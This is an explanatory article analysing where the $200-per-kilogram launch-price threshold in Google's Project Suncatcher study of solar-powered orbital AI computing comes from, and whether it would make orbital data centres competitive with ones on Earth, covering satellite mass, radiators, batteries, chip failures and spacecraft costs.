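# Launch cost thresholds in Google's Project Suncatcher analysis and the role of Starship

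## What is Project Suncatcher, and why does the price of a launch matter to it?

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project that aims to run artificial intelligence (AI) on satellites instead of in data centres on the ground. Each satellite would carry solar panels and tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for machine learning. Laser links would let a group of satellites work together much as the machines in one data centre do. Google announced the project on 4 November 2025 in *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute*. The company uses "moonshot" to mean a long research bet with an uncertain outcome, such as its quantum computing programme or the self-driving car work that became Waymo.

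Project Suncatcher would put computers in orbit to run them on solar power. AI is increasing the electricity that data centres use, and the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity generates. Collecting solar power in orbit is an old idea (Isaac Asimov used it in a 1941 short story), but sending the power down to Earth has always been the hard part. Suncatcher would avoid that problem by using the power in orbit and sending only data down to Earth.

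*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) sets out the technical case for Project Suncatcher. It outlines the satellites, reports tests of the chips and laser links, and estimates what launching the system might one day cost. Its nine Google authors are Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Travis Beals, Maria Biggs, Jessica Bloom, Thomas Fischbacher, Konstantin Gromov, Urs Köster, Rishiraj Pravahan and James Manyika. Beals, senior director of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, also wrote a plainer account for the day of the announcement, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025). A second version of the study followed in June 2026, according to *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an outside analysis of the economics of orbital data centres.

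Beals's original post and the revised study both forecast that the price of reaching low Earth orbit (LEO), the region up to about 2,000 km in altitude, may fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. The nine authors argue that launch costs would no longer be prohibitive at that price.

### The design in outline

The satellites would fly about 650 km up in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps the panels in sunlight almost all the time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a panel there would receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at mid-latitudes on Earth. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1.361 kilowatts per square metre, or about 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square metre over a year of constant light, so an eightfold gain implies about 1,500 for the panel on Earth. SpaceX, a rocket company that also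 plans to build AI satellites, gives a more cautious "more than five times" per unit of area in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

Other proposals for orbital data centres involve single structures far too big for any rocket to carry, which robots or astronauts would have to assemble in space. Google's researchers prefer many small satellites. Their illustrative cluster has 81 in a flat formation with a radius of 1 km, and the distance between neighbours varies from roughly 100 to 200 metres as they orbit.

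No satellites fly that close together today, but Project Suncatcher needs the short distances for bandwidth. In Google's ground installations, TPUs that share a training job exchange data at hundreds of gigabits per second per chip. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second in total. Google's researchers want about 10,000 gigabits per second on each link, and they think ordinary data-centre optical equipment could supply it. That equipment needs hundreds of microwatts of light at the receiver, however, while a normal long-range satellite link needs about one microwatt. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so after 5,000 km the spot is at least 95 metres in radius and a telescope 10 cm across catches almost none of it. Since the power received falls with the square of the distance, moving the satellites close together provides enough light without a stronger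 laser. In a laboratory bench test, the team sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short gap.

Holding the formation should take little fuel. The satellites follow slightly different ellipses with the same orbital period, so the cluster changes shape twice per revolution and then returns to its starting arrangement. In the ideal case, this requires no thrust. The Earth's equatorial bulge slightly disturbs this pattern. In the paper's simulation, a small adjustment to the cluster's proportions reduced the drift to under 3 metres per second per year for each kilometre of distance from the centre.

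The chips also have to survive radiation. The team tested a Trillium TPU, the sixth generation of the chip, in a proton beam. The expected dose over five years in this orbit, behind substantial shielding, is about 750 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, and no chip failed permanently from accumulated dose up to 15,000 rad. Single particles can also cause bit errors, which are a more serious problem for training than for answering users' queries. Cooling in a vacuum, fast links to the ground and repair are also unresolved. When Google announced the project, it planned to launch two prototype satellites with the satellite operator Planet by early 2027 to test the hardware in orbit.

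### Why mass drives the bill

On the ground, the weight of a server rack hardly affects what it costs to run. But rockets must carry orbital computers and everything they need, including solar panels, radiators, shielding, lasers and propellant. Each rocket can lift a limited mass, and a customer launching hundreds of satellites fills whole rockets, so the launch cost is roughly the total mass multiplied by a price per kilogram.

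Much of the design follows from this. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues state their aim as "maximizing compute per kilogram". The orbit's near-constant sun reduces the need for heavy batteries, as Beals points out, and small satellites avoid the extra material a giant structure would need to hold itself together. Other choices add mass. Technicians on Earth replace failed TPUs by hand, but in orbit the simplest remedy is to launch spares from the start, which add mass even if they are never needed. The cluster also has a five-year life, after which an operator who wants to keep the capacity must launch a full replacement.

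Cheaper launches would reduce this pressure but not remove it. Google's researchers estimate that propellant alone would keep the cost of launching on Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX is developing, above about $8 per kilogram, however many times each vehicle flies.

### Launch price and launch cost

Much of the literature uses "launch cost" for two quantities that differ widely. The *launch price* is what a customer pays, while the *launch cost* is what the launch company spends on the flight: building or refurbishing the rocket, replacing discarded parts, fuel, staff, and the launch site.

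SpaceX's Falcon 9 shows how far the price of a launch can exceed its internal cost. SpaceX reuses the rocket's first stage (the booster) and nose fairing but discards the upper stage. In *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* (2026), Spaceflight Now noted that SpaceX had raised the list price of a flight to $74 million, and cited reporting by Ars Technica that the company's internal cost for a reusable flight is $15 million. If that figure is right, about 80 per cent of the list price would be left for overheads, development and profit.

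Reuse has not made the Falcon 9 cheaper for customers in recent years. The list price was $67 million in 2022, $69.75 million in 2024 and $70 million in 2025. SpaceX has attributed increases to inflation, which may well account for most of the rise, but the company also got very good at reuse over the same period. By March 2026 it had reflown one booster 34 times. A launch company passes lower costs on to customers only when competition or a wish for more business gives it a reason to.

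The distinction between launch cost and launch price matters more to Google than to most customers. SpaceX expects to begin launching its own AI satellites as early as 2028 and will pay the cost of those flights, while Google, as an outside customer, pays the price. The $200 figure in the Suncatcher study is a launch price. The study uses the term "launch costs" loosely in several places, but its methods section refers to customer prices.

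### What a kilogram to orbit sells for today

Launch prices in dollars per kilogram vary partly because people use different figures for both the price and the payload mass. Zou and Burch, in *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*, describe the usual figure as a launch price divided by a theoretical payload capacity. SpaceX also defines capacity as "theoretical", and warns that the actual load depends on the trajectory, the weather, the shape of the payload and the tolerance for risk.

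The best-known Falcon 9 figure, about $3,170 per kilogram, comes from SpaceX's 2024 price sheet, *Capabilities & Services*. It is $69.75 million divided by 22,000 kg, but the price and the payload are for different flights. Falcon 9 could put 22,000 kg in low Earth orbit if SpaceX discarded the whole rocket. The price is for launching a satellite of up to 5.5 tonnes to a much higher transfer orbit. An expendable Falcon 9 could take 8.3 tonnes there, and the limit is presumably lower because the booster keeps some fuel to land. The figure is also out of date, since the same division with the 2026 price of $74 million gives about $3,360 per kilogram.

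Falcon Heavy, which straps three Falcon boosters together, would be much cheaper per kilogram at full capacity. *The $200/kg Threshold* puts its price at about $1,520 per kilogram, based on an advertised price of $97 million and a maximum payload of 63,800 kg. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Falcon Heavy* lists the same capacity. Few customers come near that price per kilogram. The rocket did not fly in 2025, and a payload can fill the nose fairing long before it reaches 63 tonnes.

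At the other end, SpaceX's *Smallsat Rideshare Program* lets anyone with a small satellite book a shared flight to sun-synchronous orbit, the kind Suncatcher needs. The price is $350,000 for the first 50 kg and $7,000 for each additional kilogram. An earlier version of the rideshare page listed $300,000 and $6,000. The minimum price applies even to lighter satellites, so a 10 kg satellite costs $35,000 per kilogram to launch.

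Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 per kilogram as the current launch price, based on a reusable Falcon 9. At a list price of $70 million, that implies a load of a little over 19 tonnes, which is reasonable and perhaps generous. The routine Starlink flight that Spaceflight Now covered carried 29 of SpaceX's own internet satellites, or about 16.7 tonnes at the 575 kg per satellite that the paper gives for the current model. An outside customer would have paid around $4,440 per kilogram for that flight at full list price, while SpaceX spent about $900 per kilogram, based on the reported internal cost.

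| What the figure divides | Price | Mass | Dollars per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy, advertised price over maximum load | $97 million | 63,800 kg | 1,520 |
| Falcon 9, 2024 list price over maximum load | $69.75 million | 22,000 kg | 3,170 |
| Falcon 9, 2026 list price over maximum load | $74 million | 22,000 kg | 3,360 |
| Reusable Falcon 9, as in the Suncatcher study | – | – | 3,600 |
| Falcon 9, 2026 list price over a Starlink load | $74 million | about 16,700 kg | 4,440 |
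| Rideshare to sun-synchronous orbit | $350,000 | 50 kg | 7,000 |

How far prices have to fall depends on the starting point. Reaching $200 requires a drop by a factor of 18 from $3,600, but by a factor of less than eight from Falcon Heavy's $1,520. The study uses $3,600 as the current cost to a customer of launching satellites, and about $1,800, a Falcon Heavy figure, as the starting point for projecting future prices. For a fleet the size of Suncatcher's, $3,600 better describes current prices because it refers to the rocket that makes nearly all of the flights. Even that figure may be a little low, because a rocket carries less to a 650 km sun-synchronous orbit than to the lowest orbits.

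### A thousand tonnes

Suppose Google wanted to launch 1,000 tonnes (one million kilograms) of satellites. Launching them would cost $3.6 billion at $3,600 per kilogram, or $200 million at $200 per kilogram. Spread over a five-year life, that is $720 million or $40 million a year.

A current Starlink satellite weighs 575 kg and has panels that produce about 28 kilowatts, according to the Suncatcher paper's estimate. A thousand tonnes of such satellites would be some 1,740 spacecraft with a combined solar output of about 49 megawatts, though somewhat less would reach the computers. Launching them would take 60 Falcon 9 flights with Starlink-sized loads. SpaceX had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in its entire history up to March 2026, so a thousand-tonne project is large by the industry's standards, even though 49 megawatts would supply only a modest data centre.

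The $3.4 billion difference explains why the paper treats launch as the first economic question to settle. Its launch section "does not constitute a full economic analysis", a warning repeated in the methods section. The paper compares the price of launching a kilowatt of solar capacity, averaged over the satellite's life, with what a data centre on Earth pays for a kilowatt of electricity. It leaves out buildings and other infrastructure, and also chips, on the ground that both kinds of data centre need them. It also omits the cost of making the satellites, and acknowledges that a strict comparison would need better figures for it. Beals was less careful in the blog post, where he wrote that the cost of "launching and operating" a data centre in space could come to match the energy bill of one on Earth, although the paper's calculation covers only launching. In the example above, the $200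 million covers freight but not the thousand tonnes of satellites or the cost of running them.

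## Where does the $200 per kilogram threshold come from?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google took $200 per kilogram from prices already circulating in the space industry, rather than calculating it from the needs of an orbital data centre. They then checked it against the electricity bills of American data centres. They call the two "roughly comparable", and the case for $200 rests mostly on that comparison.

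### The launched power price

A launch is a single payment for a number of kilograms, while a data centre pays for electricity continuously. To put both in the same unit, the researchers use a measure they call the *launched power price*, in dollars per kilowatt per year:

launched power price = (launch price per kg × satellite mass) ÷ (solar power × years of life)

The mass is that of the whole satellite, including the body, the panels and the equipment that does the satellite's job.

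Nobody has yet built a fleet of computing satellites to measure, so the researchers use communications satellites that already fly. Their main example is the optimised Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kg. SpaceX has not published its power, so they estimate it from the panels. Studies of how brightly the satellite reflects sunlight, together with other analyses, suggest a panel area of about 105 square metres. With sunlight at 1.361 kilowatts per square metre, and solar cells that cover 90 per cent of the panel and convert 22 per cent of the light that reaches them, the estimate is:

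105 × 1.361 × 0.90 × 0.22 ≈ 28 kilowatts

The satellite therefore weighs a little over 20 kg for each kilowatt of solar output. At $3,600 per kilogram, launching one kilowatt costs about $73,500, or $14,700 a year over a five-year life. At $200 per kilogram it costs about $4,050, or $810 a year.

The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs set to plummet* gives a slightly higher average price for 2025, $3,868 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, which would raise the $14,700 to about $15,800. The $810 does not depend on today's price.

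Google's researchers did the same calculation for an older Starlink model, OneWeb's internet network and Iridium's satellite phone network.

| Satellite | Mass (kg) | Solar power (kW) | Life (years) | $/kW/year at $3,600/kg | $/kW/year at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini, optimised | 575 | 28 (estimate) | 5 | 14,700 | 810 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 | 7 (estimate) | 5 | 26,600 | 1,470 |
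| Iridium | 860 | 2 | 12.5 | 124,600 | 6,900 |
| OneWeb | 150 | 0.8 | 5 | 135,800 | 7,500 |

The last column varies by a factor of nine even though the launch price is the same in every row. Iridium has by far the most mass per kilowatt of solar output, 430 kg, but its long life brings its yearly figure below OneWeb's. The researchers attribute the spread at least partly to the satellites' different purposes, which is fair because a company building a phone relay has little reason to minimise kilograms per kilowatt. Still, the $810 that supports the threshold comes from the best satellite in the table, and the figure for the worst is more than twice the highest electricity bill in the comparison.

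### The electricity bill on Earth

To estimate power costs on the ground, the researchers start from reported electricity prices of $0.06 to $0.25 per kilowatt-hour at American data centres suitable for machine learning. A computer that draws one kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours. The building uses more, because cooling and power conversion also need electricity. The industry measures this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity entering the building divided by the electricity reaching the computers. The researchers use a PUE range of 1.09 to 1.4.

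The cheapest case is $0.06 × 8,760 × 1.09, or about $570 a year. The most expensive is $0.25 × 8,760 × 1.4, or about $3,070 a year, which the study rounds to $3,000.

These figures are rather loose for a company that buys as much electricity as Google, and they don't include what Google itself pays. The prices come from a blog post by Nlyte, which sells data centre management software, and the overheads come from a US national laboratory's report and a Google blog post. In a footnote to the announcement, Beals described the comparison as based on "publicly reported energy costs for the data center industry".

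An orbital system would mostly have to compete with the lower end of the range, because a company planning a large data centre can choose its site and will usually look for cheap power. In an efficient building with a PUE of 1.09, $810 a year corresponds to about 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Below that electricity price, launching the kilowatt at $200 per kilogram costs more than buying it on the ground, even without counting the cost of the satellite.

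### Working backwards from the bill

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues run the formula in one direction, from a launch price to a yearly cost. Their figures are enough to run it the other way and find the launch price at which the two bills are equal:

break-even launch price = (yearly electricity bill × solar power × years of life) ÷ satellite mass

With the Starlink v2 mini's ratio of mass to power, launch matches the cheapest electricity in the range at about $140 per kilogram and the most expensive at about $740. The $200 threshold is fairly near the bottom of that band and doesn't mark any particular change. If launch only has to fall somewhere within the range of American electricity bills, $740 is low enough, and that is about half of Falcon Heavy's advertised price per kilogram at full load. If it has to match the cheapest power, $200 is about 40 per cent too high.

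The researchers calculate that a Starlink-type fleet launched at $300 per kilogram would cost about $1,200 per kilowatt per year, and note that this is still within the range of costs on Earth. A launch price 50% above the threshold would therefore pass the same test.

The break-even range shifts more with the choice of satellite than with the electricity price. It is about $78 to $410 per kilogram using the older Starlink's ratio, $17 to $87 using Iridium's, and $15 to $80 using OneWeb's. An orbital data centre built like a OneWeb satellite would need launch prices not far above the roughly $8 per kilogram that Google's researchers estimate for Starship's propellant alone.

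### How $200 became the number to beat

Besides making the electricity comparison, the study describes $200 per kilogram as a figure "often cited, by SpaceX and others" as the point beyond which launch might stop being the limiting cost of ambitious projects. It cites three references for this, none of them a SpaceX document. One is a 2024 paper by S. Janson about equatorial low orbits. The other two do contain the number, but use it for different purposes.

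The older of these is a 2011 article on alternatives to rockets by Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology at Texas A&M University. He restated the argument in 2012 in *Affordable Access to Space*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Launching a satellite then cost about $10,000 to $20,000 per kilogram, and Coopersmith thought rockets would never become radically cheaper. He wanted governments to develop systems that leave the engine and most of the fuel on the ground, such as a space elevator or laser or microwave beams that push a capsule upwards. These might reduce the price "by up to two orders of magnitude to $200/kg". In this source at least, the figure began as a hundredth of the Space Shuttle's price, and Coopersmith hoped to reach it by replacing rockets, the kind of vehicle Google is now counting on.

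Coopersmith did also use $200 as something like a threshold. In an opinion piece for SpaceNews, he considered a solar power station of one gigawatt that would weigh 3,000 tonnes and beam electricity to Earth. Launching it would cost $60 billion at $20,000 per kilogram. At $2,000 it would cost $6 billion, "still a showstopper", and at $200 it would cost $600 million, which he thought large but feasible. That judgement depends on a very light station, with only 3 kg for each kilowatt. A gigawatt of solar capacity at the Starlink v2 mini's ratio would weigh some 20,000 tonnes and cost about $4 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, which is closer to Coopersmith's showstopper than to his feasible case. (AI companies now spend far more than that on a single data centre, so $4 billion may no longer stop the show.)

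The third reference, The Strategist's *The Starship revolution in space* (2024), is a short article by Malcolm Davis for an Australian defence think tank. Davis predicts that launching on Starship will likely cost $100 to $200 per kilogram, assuming fuel, maintenance and use of the launch pad come to $10 million a flight or less. He does not argue that space industries become viable at that level.

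SpaceX's own statements, as others report them, are also forecasts. According to Zou and Burch, the company puts the historical average at about $18,500 per kilogram in its 2026 prospectus and claims that Starship could cut the cost of reaching orbit by 99 per cent or more. A 99 per cent cut from that average would leave $185. Freethink's *NASA lays out the path to space-based solar power* describes $200 as a price SpaceX hopes to achieve, and adds that the European Space Agency assumes $300 to $500 in its estimates for solar power stations.

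John Bucknell, a former SpaceX engineer, founded Virtus Solis, a start-up that wants to sell solar power from space. He has said that launch costs must fall below $200 per kilogram for such power to be competitive, as Adrien reports in *Thanks to SpaceX's Starship, this massive orbital solar power plant*. The reference list in the first version of the Suncatcher study mistakenly credited Davis's article to Virtus Solis, and the June 2026 revision corrected the name.

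The revision also removed an argument for the threshold. In November 2025, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues noted that studies of space-based solar power treat $500 per kilogram as the point of viability for launches to geostationary transfer orbit, an elongated orbit that satellites use on the way to a much higher one. Falcon Heavy can carry only about 40 per cent as much there as to low Earth orbit, so each kilogram costs about two and a half times as much. On that basis, $500 per kilogram to the transfer orbit is equivalent to $200 to low Earth orbit, which seemed to give the threshold independent support.

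However, one of the two studies behind it does not fit. NASA's (2024) report on space-based solar power equates $500 per kilogram with $50 million per launch, which implies a load of 100 tonnes. That is the load SpaceX has planned for Starship to low Earth orbit, and in NASA's design electric thrusters carry the hardware the rest of the way. The $500 therefore appears to be a price to low Earth orbit already, and multiplying it by 40 per cent would apply the discount twice. The revised paper does not explain why the passage was dropped, but without it the case for $200 depends on the electricity comparison and on citations that are mostly about other subjects.

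### A communications satellite in place of a computer

The researchers chose Starlink as the "best-in-class proxy, as the largest constellation in orbit". Size alone is a weak reason, since a large constellation can still consist of satellites unlike the ones Google needs. A better reason is that Starlink shows what an efficient manufacturer can already do. SpaceX builds the satellites in volume, with much less mass per kilowatt of solar output than the other satellites in the table.

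Even for this satellite, though, the ratio is uncertain. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives the Starlink v2 mini a mass of 800 kg, 100 square metres of panel and a solar output of 40 kilowatts. That is 20 kg per kilowatt, almost identical to Google's ratio, but the agreement is partly luck because two differences offset each other. The mass is higher, presumably because 800 kg describes the model before SpaceX optimised it, and the assumed yield of 400 watts per square metre is about 50% higher than Google's 270. Combining 800 kg with Google's yield gives about 30 kg per kilowatt and a launched power price of $1,190 at $200 per kilogram. Combining Google's 575 kg and 105 square metres with the higher yield gives less than 14 kg per kilowatt and about $550. So reasonable-looking inputs for the same family of satellites can give results that differ by a factor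 of two, and the lower result would be below even the lowest electricity price in the range.

A computing satellite would differ from either. It could do without the large antennas that connect Starlink customers, but would need chips, shielding and probably larger radiators. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and in a vacuum a satellite can lose that heat only by radiating it away. A Suncatcher satellite would run at its panels' full output almost continuously and would have to shed heat at the same rate, whereas a Starlink satellite has to run below full output some of the time because it passes through the Earth's shadow on many of its orbits.

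The threshold could also rise if satellites were lighter. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has claimed that a gigawatt of AI computing in orbit would need 10,000 tonnes of satellites. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* uses this figure to estimate a launch bill of $2 billion at $200 per kilogram. Musk's figure works out to 10 kg per kilowatt of computing, half the Starlink ratio. Over five years, the launched power price would be $400 per kilowatt per year, and launch would match the electricity bill at $285 to $1,500 per kilogram. If SpaceX can build satellites that light, launch prices would not need to fall as far as $200. But Musk's figure is for satellites that SpaceX does not expect to launch before 2028, whereas the Starlink ratio describes hardware already in orbit.

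### Panel output and computing power

Google counts kilowatts somewhat differently on the ground and in orbit. The terrestrial figure is the cost of power for one kilowatt delivered to the computers, plus the overhead added by the PUE adjustment. The orbital figure is based on one kilowatt of output from panels that are new and facing the Sun. Google does not adjust it for conversion losses, the decline in panel output with age, or the power needed to run the satellite itself, including its lasers and flight controls.

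The comparison is partly defensible. SpaceX has not published the satellite's specifications, and the Suncatcher paper presents the whole comparison as approximate. The chosen orbit also supports the comparison, because near-constant sunlight keeps the panels' average output close to the peak. In an ordinary low orbit, the average would be much lower.

The correction is easy to make once there is a design to measure. If, for illustration, 80 per cent of the solar output reached the computers, the $810 would rise to about $1,010 per kilowatt of computing power, and the break-even band would fall to between $110 and $590 per kilogram.

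### Paying for five years in advance

The study divides $4,050 by five to get $810 a year. But an operator pays for the launch up front, whereas it pays for electricity over time. Paying up front means either paying interest on a loan or giving up the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

At 10 per cent annual interest, repaying $4,050 in five equal year-end instalments costs about $1,070 a year, almost a third more than without interest. The break-even band falls to roughly $107 to $560 per kilogram. At 5 per cent, the yearly cost would be about $935. Google can borrow cheaply, but a project that might fail usually has to promise a return above the company's ordinary borrowing costs, so 10 per cent does not seem too high. The study gives no reason for leaving interest out, only a general warning that it is not a comprehensive feasibility study.

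The table compares these changes. Only the $810 in the first row is Google's result, and the other figures come from applying the same formula.

| Assumption | $/kW/year at $200/kg | Break-even launch price ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 810 | 140–740 |
| 10 per cent interest over five years | 1,070 | 107–560 |
| 80 per cent of solar output reaches the computers | 1,010 | 110–590 |
| Both of these | 1,335 | 85–450 |
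| 800 kg satellite with Google's panel yield | 1,190 | 96–505 |
| Musk's 10 kg per kilowatt of computing | 400 | 285–1,500 |

In every row, a price of $200 per kilogram would make launch cost less than the most expensive electricity in the range. Launch would cost less than the cheapest electricity only with Musk's mass figure. The threshold is therefore a reliable order-of-magnitude estimate, but a weak basis for choosing the exact price at which to build.

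### Chips, buildings and the satellite itself

The comparison can reasonably leave out the cost of chips as long as a chip does the same amount of useful work in orbit as on Earth. If chips in orbit are out of service more of the time, or the operator has to launch spares, the chip cost per unit of computing is higher in orbit and no longer cancels out.

Google's researchers have a different reason for leaving out buildings and other infrastructure, which they treat as distinct from power. This omission favours data centres on Earth, because the comparison excludes the cost of their land, buildings and grid connections.

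A larger imbalance on the other side is that the study compares the cost of delivering a generator with the full price of what a generator produces. The price of electricity on Earth normally includes the cost of building the power station, which the supplier has to recover from customers. In orbit, the power station is the satellite's own panels and their supporting structure, and the launched power price covers only carrying them up. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* attempts to estimate the total cost of data centres on Earth and in orbit.

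NASA's work on space solar power stations, the closest earlier concept to Suncatcher, shows how much this can matter. NASA's slides list $500 per kilogram as one of several conditions that must all be met for such stations to compete with renewable power on the ground. Solar cells would also have to reach 50 per cent efficiency instead of 35, hardware would have to last 15 years instead of 10, and the first servicing spacecraft would have to cost $100 million instead of $1 billion. Under its starting assumptions, NASA found that solar power from space would not be competitive even if launch were free. John Mankins, who led an earlier NASA study of the subject, objected that those assumptions combined the worst possible cases.

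## Would $200 per kilogram make orbital computing competitive with data centres on Earth?

At $200 per kilogram, an orbital data centre would probably still cost more than most data centres on Earth. In models that include the cost of satellites as well as launch, the two become equally expensive at a launch price nearer $100 per kilogram.

Whether $200 per kilogram is a useful threshold depends on the standard applied. The weakest standard is that launch is no longer prohibitively expensive. A stricter one is that launching a kilowatt of satellite costs no more than the electricity a data centre on Earth would buy. The strictest is that the whole system, including the spacecraft, is cheaper than a data centre on Earth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues claim only that $200 meets the first standard, and they use the electricity comparison as evidence.

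### Counting the whole satellite

Tim Harper's *The $200/kg Threshold* estimates the mass of a hypothetical 100-megawatt orbital data centre part by part. Every entry is an engineering estimate because nobody has built anything like it, and Harper adds 15 to 25 per cent for anything omitted. The total is 21.3 tonnes per megawatt (the same as kilograms per kilowatt) for a lightweight design, 41.4 for the reference design and 77.6 for a heavy one. These figures are based on the power used by the computers, whereas Google's Starlink proxy of a little over 20 kg per kilowatt is based on solar output.

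Launching the reference design at $200 per kilogram costs $8.28 million per megawatt. Over five years that is $1,656 per kilowatt per year, about double Google's $810. Some of the difference arises because Google's proxy, a Starlink satellite, is measured per kilowatt of solar output rather than per kilowatt of computing. If 80 per cent of that output reached computers, the proxy would rise to about 26 kg per kilowatt of computing. The reference design's extra equipment accounts for the rest of the difference. In an efficient data centre on Earth, $1,656 a year would power a kilowatt of computing at an electricity price of about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly three times the lowest price in Google's range.

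Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reached a similar weight, 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of computing, by a different method. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) derives the size of the panels and radiators from physical equations, then adds a range for everything else.

| Kilograms per kilowatt of computing | Harper, reference design | Turyshev, base case |
|---|---|---|
| Solar arrays and power distribution | 4.0 | 16.9 |
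| Radiators and cooling | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| Batteries | 1.5 | 0 |
| Computers, structure, shielding, spares and the rest | 21.0 | 5–30 |
| Allowance for unknowns | 6.9 | included above |
| Total | 41.4 | 34–59 |

The totals agree much more closely than their components do. Harper's solar arrays would have to produce 250 watts per kilogram, but in the NASA survey Harper cites, most flown spacecraft produce about 30 and the best about 200. Turyshev assumes 100 watts per kilogram and then enlarges the panels to allow for electrical losses and ageing. With Turyshev's solar figure in place of Harper's, the reference design would weigh about 57 kg per kilowatt, so 41.4 is not especially pessimistic. Launching the heavier design at $200 per kilogram would cost nearly $2,300 per kilowatt per year.

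### Getting rid of the heat

Radiators are the largest item in Harper's reference design. The heat they give off as infrared radiation follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

heat radiated = ε × σ × area × (T⁴ − T₀⁴)

Here ε is the emissivity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the surface radiates, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. T is the radiator's temperature in kelvin, and T₀ is the temperature of its surroundings, about 3 K in deep space.

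A radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 emits about 766 watts per square metre at 350 K (77°C). Harper reduces this to 65 per cent, or 498 watts, to allow for sunlight, warmth from the Earth and losses in the cooling loop. Radiating one megawatt of heat therefore takes 1,000,000 ÷ 498, or about 2,000 square metres, and at 4 kg per square metre the radiator weighs 8 tonnes.

Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the radiator area falls to about 1,180 square metres at 400 K and rises to about 3,720 at 300 K. Even 350 K (77°C) may be too hot for present chips. Forethought, a research organisation, notes in its May 2026 report that modern AI chips slow down at about 83 to 85°C and that the coolant has to be cooler than the chip, which limits it to perhaps 40 to 60°C. At 40°C, Harper's method gives about 3,100 square metres and 12.5 tonnes per megawatt.

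Forethought still expects radiators to be light. Its thin carbon-fibre panels would radiate from both faces and weigh, including plumbing, less than 6 kg per kilowatt of heat at 20°C, or less than 3 kg at 40°C. The International Space Station's radiators, a 1990s design, weigh about 77 kg per kilowatt. Nobody has flown panels like Forethought's. NASA has tested carbon-composite radiators on the ground, and Forethought's reading of those tests implies about 11 kg per kilowatt, close to Turyshev's figure.

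Some sceptics doubt that cooling on this scale is feasible. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, cites a calculation that a single orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. (Brookings lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft among its donors.) Tokos doesn't give the data centre's capacity, but the area matches Harper's figure for 100 megawatts at 350 K.

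The radiator would be enormous for one spacecraft, but Suncatcher would divide it among many satellites. Turyshev calculates that each megawatt would need 2,500 square metres of radiator, less than half the 5,640 square metres of solar panel. Cooling therefore looks more like a problem of weight and cost than a physical barrier. James Mason, an executive at Planet, Google's partner for the prototype satellites, told Via Satellite (2026) that no new physics is necessary and that the difficulty is "power and thermal and doing that economically".

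The chance that debris will puncture a radiator grows with the radiator's size and time in orbit, as Turyshev points out, so a small satellite mostly avoids this problem. A large radiator needs separate sections and valves so that one hole doesn't drain the whole loop, and these add weight too.

### Batteries, shielding and dead chips

Suncatcher's dawn-dusk orbit helps most by reducing the weight of batteries. In an ordinary orbit at 550 km, a satellite can spend about 36 minutes of every 95-minute revolution in the Earth's shadow. If each kilowatt of computing needs 1.25 kilowatts in total, as Turyshev assumes, the batteries must supply about 740 watt-hours during that time. With batteries that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram and lose a fifth of their capacity with age, the satellite needs nearly 6 kg of them per kilowatt of computing if it can use 80 per cent of the charge, or about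 15 kg if tens of thousands of cycles limit it to 30 per cent. The dawn-dusk orbit removes nearly all of this weight, though Harper still includes 0.5 to 3 kg per kilowatt because even that orbit has short eclipse seasons.

Harper allows 1 to 6 tonnes of shielding per megawatt, but shielding is cheap compared with the chips it protects. Forethought estimates that a shell 20 mm thick would cost about $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram, and the chips inside it would be worth about $9 million.

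Failed chips are a bigger expense. Forethought assumes that about 9 per cent of chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience with a large cluster on the ground. On Earth, a replacement chip can use the same rack, power supply and cooling, but in orbit the dead chip's share of the panels and radiators goes to waste. After five years only 0.91⁵, or about 62 per cent, of the original computing capacity would be left, so Forethought adds 38 per cent to the cost of launch and of all the hardware except chips.

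That penalty is rather heavy because it applies the loss at the end of year five to the entire period. Turyshev uses average output instead and gets a penalty of 27 per cent for losses of 10 per cent a year. The lower figure seems fairer for an operator who cares about the total work done, and the higher one for a customer who needs full capacity until the last day. Neither is based on measured losses of AI chips in orbit, which could turn out to be higher or lower.

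Outdated chips are also harder to replace in orbit. An operator on Earth can install newer chips in the same building, but an orbital operator has to either keep running the old ones or replace the solar panels, radiators and structure along with them.

### Adding the price of the spacecraft

Harper allows $8 million per megawatt for building the power, cooling and other spacecraft systems that support the computers. At $193 per kilogram, launching the reference design costs the same amount. Harper treats about $200 per kilogram as a threshold because, below it, launch no longer costs more than those systems.

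At $200 per kilogram, the spacecraft and its launch cost $16.28 million per megawatt, excluding chips. Harper compares this with $10 million to $14 million for a typical data centre building with its power and cooling equipment, also excluding chips. To match the building, launch prices would have to fall to $48–145 per kilogram, which Harper rounds to $50–150. The range is $94–282 for the lightweight design and $26–77 for the heavy one.

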